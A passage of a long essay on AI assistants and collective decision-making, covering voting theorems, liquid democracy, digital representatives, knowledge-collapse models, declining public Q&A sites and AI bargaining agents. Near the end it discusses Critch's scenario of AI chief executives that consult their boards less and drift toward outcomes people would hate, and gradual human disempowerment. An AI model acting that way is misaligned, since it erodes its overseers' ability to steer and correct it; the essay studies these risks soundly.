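### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the most famous result in the field. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, state it for a finite set of at least three options, which each voter ranks, with ties allowed. The procedure must turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a group ranking. No procedure can then satisfy all three of these conditions:

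- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

An example that Flanigan and Volić give with abstract candidates shows what is at stake. Here, eleven residents rank four plans for the wood.

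| Residents | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve, allotments, houses, car park |
| 1 | Reserve, allotments, car park, houses |
| 4 | Allotments, reserve, houses, car park |
| 5 | Houses, car park, reserve, allotments |

If the council compares the plans in pairs, the nature reserve wins, beating houses 6–5, allotments 7–4 and the car park 6–5. If each resident gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, houses win with 20 points to the reserve's 19. If the council repeatedly eliminates the plan with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to those voters' next choices, the car park is eliminated first, then the reserve, and allotments beat houses 6–5.

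The points method also violates independence. Nobody ranks the car park first, but if the council drops it and gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, the reserve wins with 13 points, while houses and allotments get 10 each. This happens even though no resident has changed how they rank houses against the reserve.

Flanigan and Volić describe research on about 3,000 real elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia, in which elimination and pairwise comparison picked the same winner more than 99% of the time. Arrow's theorem applies to procedures that must handle every possible set of rankings, but many of those sets never occur. If all the options lie on a single scale, such as how many houses to build, and everyone prefers options nearer their own ideal, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative.

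These theorems apply whether or not residents use AI. They limit what any per-user guarantee can deliver, but they don't prove that assistants make matters worse. Assistants might make the troublesome patterns rarer by helping people strike bargains or see that a dispute is about a single issue. Assistants might also make those patterns more common if they encourage residents to form firm views about a dozen plans where they used to consider two. The theorems don't show which will happen, because they establish only that conflicts are possible, not how often they occur.

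A town does not lose self-government by using an imperfect voting rule, as long as it can replace the rule. Self-government is at risk when somebody else picks the rule, particularly if the rule is built into software that residents never see.

### Passing a vote to someone better informed

Busy residents might prefer to hand their votes to people who know more. In liquid democracy, each person can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone else, who can pass it on with their own. This sounds like a clear improvement, since votes move only towards people with better judgment.

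Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, showed that delegating votes can make a group less accurate. They considered a question with one correct answer and voters connected by a social network. Each voter can recognise which of their contacts are more likely to be right by at least a certain margin, and may delegate to one of them. Accuracy can fall because delegation concentrates votes in fewer people. Like a shared adviser in the jury theorem, this leaves fewer separate judgments to cancel out one another's mistakes.

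Suppose 25 of 101 residents know something about drainage and are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The table shows how often the town gets the right answer, depending on how accurate the other 76 residents are and what they do with their votes.

| | Others right 60% of the time | Others right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone votes directly** | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| **Others delegate evenly among the 25** | 98.3% | 98.3% |
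| **Others all delegate to one of the 25** | 70.0% | 70.0% |

When the other residents are worse than a coin toss, delegation helps a great deal, especially if they spread their votes. When they are reasonably accurate, delegation does slight harm if they spread their votes and serious harm if they don't. Yet in every case, each delegating resident chose someone with better judgment than their own.

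A resident who knows only their own contacts can't tell whether their chosen delegate already holds 70 votes. Kahng and colleagues proved that when each voter's decision depends only on their own contacts, any procedure that brings a real gain in some large networks does real harm in others. The simplest network where such a procedure can do harm is one in which everybody knows the same well-informed person and nobody else.

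They also found that this problem can be avoided by coordinating the delegations centrally and capping how many votes one person can hold. With a low enough cap, the procedure can bring gains while keeping any loss negligible in large electorates, provided that no voter is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong. But some residents then can't give their vote to the person they chose, so protecting the group means restricting an individual choice.

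*In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that a cap is not always necessary. In its models, voters delegate partly at random, with probabilities that depend on their own competence and that of their possible delegates. Liquid democracy then does well in large groups if delegation raises the average competence behind the votes and no delegate collects too large a share of them. The original trap depends on a network that funnels everyone towards the same person, but in these models the choices are scattered enough to prevent that.

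Assistants could concentrate votes that residents would otherwise scatter among many delegates. Suppose every resident asks who in town knows most about flooding, and every assistant truthfully names the same retired hydrologist. The answer is useful to each resident, but if they all give her their votes, she decides the matter alone. If assistants also reported how many votes she already held, residents could spread their votes, although none would have much personal incentive to do so. If residents can take their votes back before the next decision, her power is at least temporary.

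### Agents that stand in for people

Residents could also delegate to software. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett and colleagues (2025) trained language models to express individuals' preferences in a group seeking consensus. They judged a digital representative by whether the procedure would reach an equivalent outcome with it in the person's place. This is a sensible test because a representative can phrase things differently from the person without changing the decision. Their case study showed that training such representatives is feasible, but not that residents should let them vote unsupervised.

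*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) measures how well models predict individual choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models, now several generations old, on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, who were described to the models only by characteristics such as age, education and political leaning. The best model predicted 76.7% of their choices correctly, and the next best about 70%.

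A model's predictions could be useful for estimating the whole group's views even though many of the individual predictions were wrong. A random 5% of the volunteers did not reliably show how popular each proposal was with the full group, explaining only about 30% of the variation in popularity. Adding the model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

But all six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives' and centrists', and graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without a degree. Errors that are more common on one side can reverse a close vote, as happened when every assistant described the new houses too favourably. Some models also changed their answer when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, which residents would not accept from a human representative.

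Gudiño-Rosero also built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. Each agent had to adopt the position its lawmaker had taken in a recorded vote and explain it from the record. For twelve proposals that later went to a popular vote, another model drafted a joint statement for each party and revised it over five rounds in response to the agents' comments.

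Gudiño-Rosero tested whether these statements reflected the range of views inside a party better than the party's own press release did. He sorted the agents into factions by how their lawmakers had voted, and counted a faction as covered if its agents, on average, rated themselves well represented. The table shows how often the joint statement covered clearly more factions than the press release.

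| Party | Proposals on which the joint statement did better |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 |

The lawmakers did not rate any of the statements, so the result depends on how accurately the agents represent them. Gudiño-Rosero checked this by comparing the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on what the same lawmakers later said about the same proposals. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The Centre's nine out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Comparing the joint statements with press releases also favors the joint statements somewhat, because a press release is meant to persuade voters and show a united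 front, not to list every view in the party.

Wide coverage also has a drawback for voters. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a statement can include a minority's concerns in a single smooth text and so hide the disagreement voters need to see when they choose between parties. A resident who read such a statement about the wood might learn that the council cares about floods, housing and trees, but not that three councillors thought the survey was wrong.

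Even flawless digital representatives would only supply the preferences and judgments that the theorems of Sen, Arrow, and List and Pettit take as their starting point. They might also make the discursive dilemma more common, because one of their attractions is that citizens could decide on policies one at a time instead of choosing between parties that each offer a fixed bundle. Suppose a third of residents want lower taxes and the same services, another third want better services paid for by higher taxes, and the rest want lower taxes and better services, paid for by borrowing. If representatives vote faithfully on each item, two-thirds will support lower taxes, two-thirds will support better services and two-thirds will oppose borrowing. These three results can't all be carried out together, so someone still has to decide which majority to overrule.

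## Personal answers and the stock of shared knowledge

Whoever decides which majority to overrule will need to understand the town's finances, just as residents voting on the wood need to understand how water moves through the valley. People often pick up such knowledge while solving their own problems. A resident who wants to know whether her cellar will flood might study old maps, talk to neighbours and watch the stream after rain. In doing so, she also learns something about the valley that she can pass on. If an assistant can tell her about the cellar, she saves several evenings, but the town has one fewer person who has studied the valley.

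*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which very accurate personal advice can eventually leave a community with no useful general knowledge, even though each person acts sensibly in taking the advice.

### Two kinds of knowledge

In the model, everyone has to answer a general question, which is the same for the whole community, and a specific question about their own situation. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has the other. Knowing the exact depth of a cellar is little help to someone with no idea how high the water rises. In the simplest version, a person gains one point for getting both questions right and nothing otherwise, so they can expect to gain

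Q(K) × Q(P) − the cost of effort

where K is the precision of the community's general knowledge, P is the precision of what the person knows about their own situation, and Q is the chance that an estimate with that precision is close enough to the truth. The second precision is

P = b + ke + a

where b is what the person knows anyway, e is their effort, k is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and a is the precision of the AI's advice.

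Effort also adds a little to general knowledge. Each contribution is too small for the contributor to notice any benefit, so people ignore it when they decide how hard to work. It is a positive externality. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. The next generation's general knowledge follows from

1 / K(next) = 1 / (K + cNe) + d

where N is the number of people who pool what they learn, c is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and d is how fast the world changes.

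People put more effort into learning about their own situation when there is more general knowledge, because that learning is then more useful. Better AI advice reduces their effort, because someone who already has a good answer gains little by improving it. The advice adds nothing to general knowledge, so general knowledge declines as people make less effort, which gives them even less reason to learn.

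### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. Suppose a community has very little general knowledge and makes just enough effort to maintain it, and then half of that knowledge disappears. Maintaining the remaining half takes a quarter of the original effort. If the elasticity is 2, people still make half the original effort, and knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they make only an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

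With an elasticity below 4, better AI advice lowers the level at which general knowledge settles, but that level stays above zero. With an elasticity above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it. Better advice raises the starting amount needed to avoid this, and once the advice is accurate enough, the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with.

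The table gives an example with an elasticity of 5, b = 1, k = 4, cN = 100 and d = 0.1, values I chose for illustration. The first column shows how often people would be right about their own situation if they made no effort. The other columns show where a community that starts with plenty of knowledge ends up.

| Right about own situation without effort | Right about the general question | Right about both | Gain after the cost of effort |
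|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 99% | 76% | 0.70 |
| 78% | 97% | 78% | 0.76 |
| 84% | 84% | 71% | 0.71 |
| 86% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Moderately good advice helps here because it saves people effort with little loss of general knowledge. Further improvements do more harm than good, and the last one, from 84% to 86%, does severe harm. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, improving accuracy beyond a certain level always lowers long-run welfare, even when the elasticity is below 4.

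In the model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare. If twice as many people pooled their findings in the example, a community with the most accurate advice would get both questions right 72% of the time instead of never. But the returns diminish strongly, because the accuracy of advice that a very large community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people pooling.

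Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a policy of suppressing AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently adding noise to keep the advice's accuracy below the harmful level. This would conflict with the per-user guarantee, because an assistant that deliberately gave a resident less accurate advice about her cellar would not be informing her honestly.

### Who else adds to the stock

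In this model everyone is alike, lives for one period and learns only for their own benefit. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older experts who want to pass on what they know, and a good chatbot doesn't remove that reason to contribute. She compares these experts to grandmothers, who in many societies support younger relatives with skills built up over decades.

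Acemoglu and colleagues had already shown that a steady supply of knowledge from another source rules out total collapse, although they were thinking of data generated by AI. In the example, if the community with the most accurate advice received a supply equal to about 1% of what its members contributed before AI, people would get both questions right 67% of the time. The zero in the table therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nobody contributes for any other reason.

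A town with a retired hydrologist who keeps rainfall records is much safer than the model suggests, if someone takes over from her. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research on a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, which found that the people who left after ChatGPT arrived were mostly newer users, while experienced contributors stayed. This supports Robbins for now, but experienced contributors start as new users, so the site may have fewer of them later.

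Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the externality is real but doubt that collapse will follow. Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, and it probably varies a great deal. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they won't stop learning because a machine gives good answers. People also feared earlier inventions, including writing, and general knowledge did not collapse, though Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI differs because it replaces a step of reasoning.

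Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as it has by predicting the structures of proteins. This objection is strong in science and mathematics but weaker for local knowledge, because an AI can't work out where water stood in a particular field last winter unless a person or a sensor recorded it.

If AI advice stays good in fields that rely on it heavily, that is weaker evidence against the theory than they suggest, because the basic model predicts that people will lose the general knowledge they need to use the advice, not that the advice itself will get worse. A better test, which they also propose, is whether people spend the effort they save on harder problems and share what they find. If people do, general knowledge could grow.

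### One adviser for the whole town, or several

AI could also do the pooling. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a combined answer back to them. People start with independent impressions and repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. In each round the AI's answer becomes

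ρ × its previous answer + (1 − ρ) × the average of people's current opinions

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is high if the AI updates slowly. People then give the AI's answer some weight alongside their contacts' opinions. Everyone eventually agrees, but the consensus may give some people's first impressions too much influence.

Suppose 8,000 residents live in the valley and 4,000 on the hill, and any two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they live in the same area. If everyone has equally good information, the valley's impressions should count for 67% of the consensus. Without AI they count for 76%, because people in the larger group mostly hear from each other. The table shows what happens with an AI that gives every resident's opinion equal weight. The slow version keeps 90% of its previous answer each round, and the fast one keeps 10%.

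| Weight people give the AI | Valley's influence, slow AI | Valley's influence, fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| **20% in both areas** | 69% | 72% |
| **5% in the valley, 80% on the hill** | 72% | 79% |

The slow AI preserves more of what people thought before they influenced one another, while the fast one copies opinions that the valley already dominates. When hill residents rely heavily on the fast AI, they hear those opinions instead of their neighbours' and have less influence than they would without any AI.

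The main theorem concerns an AI whose designers don't know exactly how segregated the community is or who relies on the AI most. If the AI updates faster than a certain speed, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus in every situation the designers might face, but below that speed some choices do. Giving the smaller group extra weight is also unreliable, since it can overcorrect when the groups mix freely and backfire when they hardly mix.

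The alternative is several local aggregators, each covering one topic and learning from the group that knows about it. In the model, they improve learning on every topic compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of training weights can't favour both valley residents on flooding and hill residents on landslips. This advantage depends partly on the model's assumptions that the designers know which group is informed about each topic and that this group relies more on its own aggregator. The people best informed about the drainage survey may be harder to identify.

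### What has happened to public questions

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has had the steepest decline in public contributions. New questions fell from about 1.34 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The site received 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month.

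Chatbots can't be the whole explanation. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before them, and that new users had complained for years about hostile treatment. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found a similar mixture of causes on a smaller forum for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but experts had started leaving earlier. Users with the highest reputations wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022.

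Losing questions might do little harm if only the repetitive ones disappear. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that basic questions about the programming language Python fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7% over the three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, where chatbots had plenty of material to learn from. But the number of advanced questions may still have fallen, because the total shrank so much. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have dropped from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

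Reddit looks different. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give advice on topics such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts did not increase enough to hide a substantial decline in human-written ones.

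Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and found changes between types of community as large as those that other studies had attributed to ChatGPT. By 2024–25, posts to the advice communities were up 24%, although changes in how Google used Reddit may have contributed. Programming may be unusual because a programmer can quickly check a chatbot's code by running it. Answers about a lease or a planning rule are harder to check, so people may still want to hear from someone with experience.

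*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the evidence on Wikipedia as mixed, with only muted effects on editing. But *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, edits to project pages, where editors discuss rules and organise their work, fell by 22% relative to edits to articles. Edits to the discussion pages attached to them fell by 25%. There was no sign of a continuing decline. The timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the drop, and fewer edits could equally mean less bureaucracy or less self-government.

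Wikipedia's editors can still make rules. The English edition permits AI only under narrow conditions and allows quick deletion of AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed. Careful editing may also affect how much AI text a site accumulates. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked words that language models overuse across 170 question-and-answer sites. These words became about 29% more common on the third of the sites where people edited answers least, and no more common on the third where people edited answers most. Liu could not observe who used AI, so editing may not explain the difference.

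None of these studies tested whether a community with fewer public questions makes worse collective decisions or finds it harder to reverse them, so the link to self-government remains an assumption. Kallel and El Louadi add that some of the missing discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Those may be nearly as good for a programmer, but a town needs some of its knowledge in public. If 300 residents each learn from an assistant that their cellar is at risk, and none mentions it, the council may never notice that all the cellars are downstream of the wood.

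How much people learn in private is also somewhat uncertain. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which Kallel and El Louadi discuss, people who had written essays with a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. Most of the model users could not quote from the essays they had just produced. The experiment was small and short. Workplace studies have found that AI helps people, especially beginners, do their jobs better, but they measured performance with the AI available, so they don't show what the workers could do without it.

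### When a model learns from the people it advises

A community can also keep gathering evidence and still fail to correct a mistake. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled an AI that learns from its users while they learn from it. Each user regularly makes a fresh, unbiased measurement of some quantity. But the users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, when it partly repeats what they told it, and the AI makes the same mistake about them. The group becomes permanently attached to a false belief if

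number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's stated belief and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, both values need only be slightly above 0.1. New evidence keeps arriving, but the echoes of old opinions grow faster.

This would be a lasting loss of the ability to revise a judgment, so it comes closer to collective disempowerment than a single bad decision does. Whether it happens depends on how the AI counts opinions. If the AI gave each of 12,000 residents a weight of 1/12,000, the product would stay below 1 as long as residents trusted the AI less than themselves. The danger arises when the AI treats 12,000 people who have all consulted the same assistant as 12,000 independent sources.

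Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

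Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. The messages also show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for work may mention fewer moral and political ideas without changing their mind about any.

A loop like this is easier to break if people can check an answer for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues (2026) in which people can learn from an AI that tracks the population's average. Easy copying brought no lasting benefit overall, a result known as Rogers' paradox, unless people learned for themselves whenever a copied answer failed. Residents could do that with the drainage survey if they noticed the stream rising higher than predicted and some of them still knew how to measure it.

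## Markets and bargaining between unequally represented parties

A resident who can measure the stream has some influence over the council, because the council needs her measurements. If a sensor and an AI model take over the job, she still has her vote, but the council has one less reason to keep her support. Kulveit and colleagues built their theory of gradual disempowerment on losses of influence like this.

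Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer large institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or buying elsewhere, and without trying, because an economy or a state that runs on human work has to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so firms mostly employ people to make things for people. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters even more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

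Their closest existing example is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can often ignore most of the population as long as they keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might do the same. The comparison has limits, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A state has a reason to serve people it needs, but laws and habits can also make it serve them.

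Incomes could rise throughout this process, as they did in the village that handed its budget to a management company. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect people's living standards, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would depend less on them.

### A loyal assistant for everyone

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that giving everybody an AI representative loyal to them alone would not be a sufficient remedy.

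Companies and governments would get representatives too, given how much they are spending on the technology. Their representatives could also be stronger, because anyone with money can buy more computing power. A resident with a cheap model might face a company running an expensive one at full capacity. A rich company can already hire better lawyers, but a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them because they are human. Kulveit bets that clever opponents will lose that chance once companies do their thinking with AI. Even if all agents were equally capable, a company could design its agents to share information and follow one plan, while residents' agents would be working for people who want different things.

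A simple bargaining model shows what a stronger agent might be worth. Suppose the council would sell the wood for anything above £2 million and the developer would pay up to £5 million. The price, in millions of pounds, is

2 + 3α

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the £3 million difference that the council's side wins. If the two sides bargain equally well, α is one half and the price is £3.5 million. If the developer's better agent reduces α to 0.2, the price is £2.6 million. The town loses £900,000, or £75 for each adult, although it still does better than if it had not sold.

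Nobody knows how far a given difference in capability would move α. Kulveit says that there is no theory of this, and that his research group had to cut its bargaining experiments almost to nothing for lack of money.

Bargaining skill also can't make up for being cheap to replace. Suppose a worker would do a job for £20,000 a year and a machine would cost the employer £40,000. An agent that wins half the difference gets the worker £30,000. If the price of the machine falls to £20,500, even a perfect agent can't get the worker more than that.

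But people have sources of power besides their work. Greenblatt (2025) recommends personal AI representatives that would help people manage their wealth, plan politically and protect their rights as shareholders and voters. A vote counts the same whether or not a machine can do the voter's job. This is a good reply to the example of the worker, but it offers less to someone with no savings and depends on elected bodies continuing to make the important decisions.

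Kulveit hopes that representatives will help at the margin, and he would rather people had them than not. He and his colleagues had earlier listed them among their proposed remedies. But he thinks people will also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

### The case for cheap bargaining

The opposing case starts from an idea of the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining took no time, effort or money, a polluter and a neighbour would settle their dispute privately, with one paying the other, whenever a deal could leave both better off. In practice, people have to find each other, agree terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth.

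Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of the transaction costs of bargaining. In one of his examples, a family's agent takes account of their child's asthma and quotes delivery trucks a fee for using the street. Each truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route, while a neighbour in labour gets through free. The town would not need a blanket ban on trucks, which would treat trivial and serious nuisances alike.

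Krier argues nearly the opposite of Kulveit about coordination. Companies are already organised, so making it easier to organise should help everyone else more. He imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for accepting a factory's emissions. Today those residents might never learn that they had a common interest.

Even a resident with a weak agent might gain. *Transaction Costs* (2020) describes how a deal can fail because one side expects too small a share of it to cover the cost of negotiating. Suppose a resident and a builder could gain £400 between them by moving the hours of noisy work, but the resident expects to get only £80 of it. If negotiating costs her £100 in time and advice, she won't negotiate, and the £400 is lost. If an assistant brings her cost down to £5, she negotiates and ends up £75 better off, though the builder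 still takes most of the gain. This is roughly what Kulveit's help at the margin would look like.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect several other benefits for consumers. Most people buy a house only a few times in their lives and face professionals who handle sales every week, but an agent could draw on the experience of millions of sales. It could read every clause of a phone contract and avoid tariffs that are profitable because customers misjudge their own usage. It could also bargain patiently for months, since it gives up no free time to do so. Britain's research agency ARIA has adopted a similar outlook. In a thesis for one of its programmes, Obadia (2026) envisions agents as people's "faithful representatives", able to negotiate and check agreements cheaply.

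Whether money buys a decisive advantage depends on how much a deal improves with extra computing power. Krier observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues think that an agent's price might rise with the stakes if performance depends on computing power, but that the returns are unlikely to increase indefinitely. A cheap agent can probably find nearly everything there is to find about a kettle. The sale of the wood might involve 600 pages of surveys, guarantees and planning conditions, so an expensive agent could outdo a cheap one by much more.

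Shahidi and colleagues do not claim that markets will improve overall. Sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare, or use what agents reveal to charge each customer the most they will pay. Applications that take little effort to write can also overwhelm whoever has to read them by arriving in large numbers, as the courts and the planning clerk have already found.

### Who starts with which rights

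Who holds the right at the start can change the outcome, even when agents bargain perfectly and at no cost. Suppose a trucking firm saves £600 a year by taking a shortcut through a family's street. The family would want at least £1,000 to put up with the fumes, but could pay only £300 to avoid them. If the family starts with a right to clean air, the trucks stay away because the firm won't pay £1,000 to save £600. If the firm starts with a right to use the street, the trucks come through because the family can't pay the £600 needed to stop them.

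Krier accepts that unequal wealth can shape a bargain. In his example, a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. Krier calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start with existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics, which he thinks AI agents could also improve. For decisions about community values, he wants everyone to have equal weight regardless of wealth. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and to forbid some things outright, such as engineered pandemics, rather than let anyone put a price on them.

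Krier suggests public vouchers for agents, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, to keep poorer people from losing out. The vouchers would provide generous help for democratic decisions and none for disputes about parking. A reader commenting on his essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, objects that agents may differ in intelligence much more than people do, so a world where everything is settled by contract could still favour the rich. Vouchers would set a minimum standard without limiting what a company could spend above it.

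Honest agents would also discover a weakness in one of Krier's mechanisms, a bargaining club for homeowners facing a developer. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, the software combines the figures into one offer, and everyone gets the same price. The homeowner with the highest figure can gain by exaggerating, although Krier says that exaggerating would not benefit anyone. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, so the common price has to be £30,000 and the developer pays £90,000. The first two gain nothing by exaggerating slightly. But the third homeowner's figure sets the price, and if the developer would go up to £150,000, she could enter £50,000 and get it. An honest assistant would tell her this, and would also warn her that guessing too high could wreck the deal. Krier proposes taxing the price that people claim, which would discourage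 exaggeration but would also take money from people whose high figures were sincere.

### Could aligned agents agree to stop?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies that increasingly trade with one another and stop serving people. In the discussion below the post, Critch explained how this could happen even if each company had an AI chief executive that served its board fairly well. Consulting the board takes time, so a board that fears falling behind tells the chief executive to consult it less. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on consultation, but none wants to stop alone, and competition law may hinder an agreement.

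Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that such chief executives would not really be aligned. He told AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, that he calls an AI aligned if it "is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI that kept its board content from day to day while heading for an outcome the board would hate would not meet that standard. An aligned one would explain the danger and ask for help avoiding it.

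Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much influence people lose by holding on to human aims in a competitive world. Christiano estimated that if he saved 95% of his income when the average was 99%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is smaller, about 31%, because his own wealth would grow roughly 6,900-fold. On these figures, people could spend a good deal on living well while keeping much of their share of the world's wealth. Critch believes the pressure to give up human aims is stronger, because organisations that want influence will often copy or invest in whichever rival has gone furthest in replacing people. Replacing people can then spread even if no single rival wins.

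Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that well-aligned systems can still fail disastrously at bargaining, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the systems themselves. The sale of the wood could fail this way on a small scale if the council's agent publicly committed to accepting no less than £4 million, expecting the developer to give in, while the developer's agent committed to paying no more than £3 million. There would be no sale, even though any price between £2 million and £5 million would have suited both sides. Each agent would have been trying to do what its user wanted, but would have misjudged the other.

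Christiano's argument is strongest when the outcome would be terrible for everyone, because every agent then has a reason to look for a way out. It is weaker when one side benefits. If the developer gains from having the better agent, that agent can be perfectly aligned with the developer and have no reason to change anything. This doesn't refute Christiano, who was responding to a scenario in which everyone is ruined, but unequal representation is a different problem from the one he and Critch debated.

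### How agents have traded so far

The most direct test of unequal representation is Project Deal, an office trial in which Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger Claude model and others a weaker one. People with the stronger model got better results, and those with the weaker one did not seem to notice that they had done worse. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference.

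This supports Kulveit's claim about stronger agents, at least for cheap second-hand goods and small differences between models. Similarly, in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over consumer products as buyers and sellers, and found that different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. Some models also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals, which reflects a failure to serve their own user rather than the other side's power.

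In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a larger market, where agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the highest possible total welfare when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but results became much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

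That result counts against the hope that agents will compare everything on offer. It also suggests that a company could win easily by replying first, which takes fast computers but no skill at persuasion. Developers can probably train agents out of accepting the first proposal, but a gap between cheap and expensive agents could persist however much agents improve.

Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to resist the nudges that work on human shoppers. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock online shop where they randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored". But a product's position on the page also affected their choices, and different models preferred different positions. Their purchases tended to concentrate on a few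 products, and a seller could gain sales by rewording a description to suit them. Sellers may therefore still be able to steer agents by different means, and a seller that can afford to test its wording on every popular model has an advantage over one that can't.

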